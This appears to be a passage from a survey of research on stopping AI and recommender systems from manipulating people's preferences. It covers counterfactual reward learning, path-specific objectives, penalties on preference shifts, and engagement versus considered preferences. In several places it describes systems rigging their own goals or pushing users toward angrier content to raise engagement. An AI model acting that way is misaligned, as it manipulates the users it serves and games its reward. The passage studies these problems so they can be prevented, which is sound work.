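Designers can remove much of a system's incentive to influence people, but no method tested so far stops all of the influence, and most of the tests have been simulations. A myopic system, which is rewarded only for the next click or reply, can't plan to change anyone, but this also keeps it from planning for what people want in the long run. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to keep the long-term planning without the influence.

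### Learning the goal a person would have given

Suppose a developer tells a system to pursue whatever goal is written in an envelope. If someone wrote the goal an hour ago, the system can only read it, but if someone will write it an hour from now, the system can write an easier one first. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) suggest instead telling the system to pursue the goal that would have been in the envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the system on. The system can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from that note about what the envelope would otherwise have held.

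This is counterfactual learning. The designer picks a fixed default policy, and the system learns the goal that a person would have given if the system had followed that policy. For each way the world might be, μ, the probability of a goal R is

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h)

Here h is a history, meaning everything the system would have done and observed, and P(R | h) is the chance that it would then have settled on R. The formula doesn't include the system's real actions. Those actions can help the system find out which world it is in, but they can't change the goal that goes with that world. The process is therefore uninfluenceable, since the learned goal depends only on facts outside the system's control.

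Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a small grid. The robot had to find out whether it should be a banker or a doctor, and the first parent it asked determined the answer. Money was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracted 0.1 from the score. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother, so the counterfactual robot's goal was the career she would name. The scores below treat her answer as the correct one.

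| What the parents would say | Ordinary robot | Score | Counterfactual robot | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money at once | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once | 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |
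| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" | Asks the father | 5.2 | Asks the father | 5.2 |

In the first two rows, both robots already know what the parents would say. The ordinary robot in the second row knows that either parent would answer "doctor", but it never asks, because until it asks it counts as undecided, and an undecided robot gets half credit for the money.

The counterfactual robot did well because it knew, or could find out, what the mother would have said. A real system would have to predict a person's answer to a question it might never ask. Designers would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "mother" precisely in advance. Armstrong and colleagues accept that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, meaning the system can shift which goal it ends up with. Developers who want an uninfluenceable process therefore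 give up some of their ability to correct mistakes.

The choice of default policy also strongly affects the goal. The mother's answer counted because the default was to send the robot to her. Suppose an assistant had to learn what a resident would have said about her park in a standard questionnaire. If she had no figure in mind, the questionnaire's wording would largely determine the goal. Even when a system can't influence its goal, it may still change people in order to achieve it. An assistant that correctly worked out that Derek would have asked to become a poet could still push him into a life he hated.

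### Ignoring gains that pass through a person's wants

Another approach is to let a system change people's wants but never reward it for doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, explain this with a causal diagram. For a recommender, one path runs from its action through users' loyalty to its reward, and another runs from its action through users' preferences to its reward. The recommender has an incentive to control anything on these paths, including both loyalty and preferences.

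A path-specific objective includes an action's effects through loyalty and excludes every effect that passes through preferences, but only when calculating the score. Designers choose a default action and predict how preferences would develop under it. They then score every other action as if preferences had developed that way.

Suppose a video site can show Leah either cooking videos or angry political clips for two days. Cooking videos earn 5 a day and don't change her tastes. Angry clips earn 4 on the first day, but they give her a taste for anger and earn 9 on the second. An ordinary long-term recommender compares 5 + 5 = 10 with 4 + 9 = 13 and shows the angry clips. A path-specific recommender with cooking as its default scores the second day using the tastes she would have had after a day of cooking videos. It therefore values the angry clips at 4 + 4 = 8 and shows the cooking videos.

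But if the angry clips earned 6 on the first day, they would be worth 6 + 6 = 12 even by Leah's original tastes. The path-specific recommender would then show them, and her tastes would change even though the recommender would gain nothing from the change.

The method is therefore safe only if people's wants are stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as holding up against actions that aren't aimed at changing them. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face pressure from many directions, but they say that stability is hard to prove. The experiment on X is some evidence against stability, since the feed changed people's views whether or not doing so served the algorithm's objective.

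Users' preferences also shifted in a simulation that tested path-specific scoring, in which twenty small neural networks recommended ten kinds of article to ten types of user. Users who clicked came back more often, and everyone grew more interested in whatever they saw. The best recommenders regularly replaced the worst, and this selection favoured recommenders that made their users more predictable. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in preferences with no real loss of accuracy, while still letting users' loyalty change, as intended. But the drift continued, and even a random recommender caused some. Accurate recommendation was enough to change users' preferences, because it showed people the same topics more often.

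The method is also difficult to apply, because designers have to draw the causal diagram, measure people's beliefs and wants, and decide which of these a system mustn't be rewarded for changing. When a system acts over more than one step, experiments can't determine the scores, because nobody can observe how well an action would have scored if a person's tastes had developed differently. Designers have to simulate this or make further assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals, including counterfactual learning, are special cases of their method, so those proposals also require people's wants to be stable.

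### Penalising the changes a recommender would cause

A designer can also try to predict how a recommender would change people and train it to avoid those changes, whether or not it would profit from them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose four steps:

1. Train a model on records of what a site offered people and what they chose, so that it learns to estimate their preferences and how these develop.
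2. Use the model to simulate the same people with a new recommender before anyone releases it.
3. Compare the predicted changes with a baseline that seems reasonably safe.
4. Train the recommender with a penalty for departing from the baseline.

In the experiments, the penalised recommender maximized the sum of three scores for the items a person picked: one based on her preferences at that moment, one on her initial preferences, and one on the preferences she would have developed with random recommendations. The last two sets of preferences were the baselines.

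The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. The preferences started near 130 degrees and drifted towards ones that were easier for the recommender to satisfy. Users' choices were more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving their preferences there. Carroll and colleagues designed the test this way so that there would be some manipulation to prevent.

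| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender concentrated users in one part of the circle, and the one that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines. It reduced engagement by about 30%, which Carroll and colleagues consider slight but a company might not. The penalised recommender was trained to achieve the higher scores in the last two columns, so they are evidence that the training worked but not that users were better off.

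These results assume that designers know exactly how users' preferences develop. When the recommenders trained on a model learned from past records instead, the penalised one still did far better on the sum of the three scores (15.5 against 3.4). The learned model ranked the two correctly, but it estimated the total for the unpenalised, manipulative recommender at 7.2, about twice the true value.

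Choosing the baseline is the hardest part. Using people's initial preferences brings back the problem of reward lock-in. A path-specific objective avoids this problem because it gives the system no incentive to change people's preferences or keep them fixed. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare users' preferences with what they would become if users could see and absorb everything on offer, but nobody can measure that. They use random recommendations instead, which also influence people and, in the simulation, moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. Adding up several scores gives some protection against a bad baseline, but the penalty will still discourage some good changes, such as getting someone interested in opera.

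### Considered answers in place of clicks

All of these methods require knowing what people want, which recommenders mostly infer from what people click on and watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The empty bowl could mean that she loved the chips or that she was hoping he would take them away.

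In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side carries on automatically with probability p. The considered side stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, it gets nothing more from the session, though it can leave only when the impulsive side lets it. If each item is worth v while the interest lasts and the time would be worth W elsewhere, the averages are

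session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The second part of each formula comes from items that she watches only on impulse. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. With no impulsive viewing, she watches five items on average and gains 5. If the platform makes its items harder to stop watching, so that p rises to 0.8, she watches nine and gains only 1. If it makes them more interesting instead, so that q rises to about 0.89, she gains 9, but the platform still sees her watch nine items.

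If p keeps rising, her engagement peaks just before her benefit falls to zero and she quits. Engagement can therefore mislead even a platform that only wants its users to be happy, which is the kind Kleinberg and colleagues assume. They don't conclude that engagement is always a bad guide, because people who consume more of some content, the digital equivalent of salad, are better off.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement differs from what people say they want. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the algorithm's top ten tweets and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like these. Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political choices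 less (by 0.18). The algorithm's choices were also angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and made users feel worse about that side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer.

The researchers then took about twenty tweets per user and picked the ten that the user had said they most wanted. These were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's ten, but almost entirely because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Using civility to break ties between tweets that a user wanted equally largely fixed this problem. The problem might also matter less on a real platform, which has far more than twenty tweets to choose from.

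The experiment is good evidence that what people click on differs from what they say they want. It doesn't show how a feed based on their answers would affect them, because nobody used one. Such a feed might reinforce a preference for hearing only from one's own side, which people seem to hold even when they stop to think about it.

Platforms also have few such answers, and people tire of giving them. Users can instead try to teach the algorithm by ignoring content that tempts them. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they would have to plan for this to be worthwhile. Suppose someone wants calm music while she works, which is worth 10 to her, but the service keeps offering her favourite singer, who distracts her and is worth 8. She has to turn the singer down, and lose the 8, before the service learns what she wants.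 If other users' tastes otherwise dominate what the service plays, this pays only if she plans more than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5

recommendations ahead. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to plan more than ten ahead. Someone who plans less far ahead will play the singer every time, and the service will go on offering more.

A button for signalling disinterest reduces this burden, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. If the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and the nuisance of pressing the button counts as 1, then by Shirali's formula she has to plan only 3.5 recommendations ahead. This result is theoretical and assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm correctly anticipates how they behave. It suggests that an easily found button is worth having. But the users who most need protection are those who plan least,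 and the button still relies on them to plan ahead and press it.

### Changing how people are asked

Better questions can help when people form a want while answering. A developer could repeat some questions, as Ghafouri and colleagues suggest. She could also ask half of her annotators which reply is "more useful" and the other half which is "more helpful", then rely only on the rankings both halves agree on. Like Bernheim and Rangel's rule of counting only choices that never conflict, this method gives no guidance on pairs where the wording changes the ranking, which are often the pairs where the developer needs it most.

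A "no opinion" option can discourage people from making up opinions, but it may also hide real ones. In the study of the non-existent Public Affairs Act, far fewer people gave an opinion when interviewers first asked whether they had one. However, *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Jon Krosnick and colleagues, 2002) found in nine experiments that leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time. People chose "no opinion" more often late in a survey and when they were making little effort, which suggests that some had opinions they didn't report. Tired annotators might likewise use the option to skip difficult comparisons. Developers could still offer it, but they should check who uses it and when.

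Letting people deliberate, by giving them time, information or discussion before they answer, does more to help them form a view, and some evidence suggests it makes their answers more stable. When Joseph Cook and colleagues (2007) asked people in Hue, Vietnam, about buying vaccines, those who had a night to think it over gave fewer inconsistent answers and were willing to pay less. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read differently framed articles about campaign finance. The framing stopped affecting their opinions if they then talked with people who had read the other version, but not if everyone in the group had read the same one. Petitmengin's interviews, which helped people notice swapped photographs, also suggest that deliberation makes answers more stable.

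More thought doesn't always help, however. Timothy Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first had to analyse their reasons tended to choose different posters from the others, and were less happy with their choice a few weeks later. They may have relied on the reasons that were easiest to put into words.

The more basic objection is that deliberation is itself an influence. In 2019, James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other issues. The organizers chose the format, the briefing materials and the experts whom participants could question. On most of the proposals that had divided the parties most sharply, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. A year later, the participants' voting still differed from that of a control group, a longer-lasting effect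 than those found in most of the chatbot experiments.

Defenders of deliberation can reply that participants knew what was happening, heard from several sides and could object, which fits Ammann's idea of a legitimate change. This reply is strong for a public meeting with balanced materials, but much weaker for a private discussion with a chatbot whose developer wants a particular answer. Even a well-run deliberation produces an answer the person wouldn't have given beforehand. A developer who records her answers before and after deliberation can at least see how far the process moved her and ask which answer she would rather have the system use.
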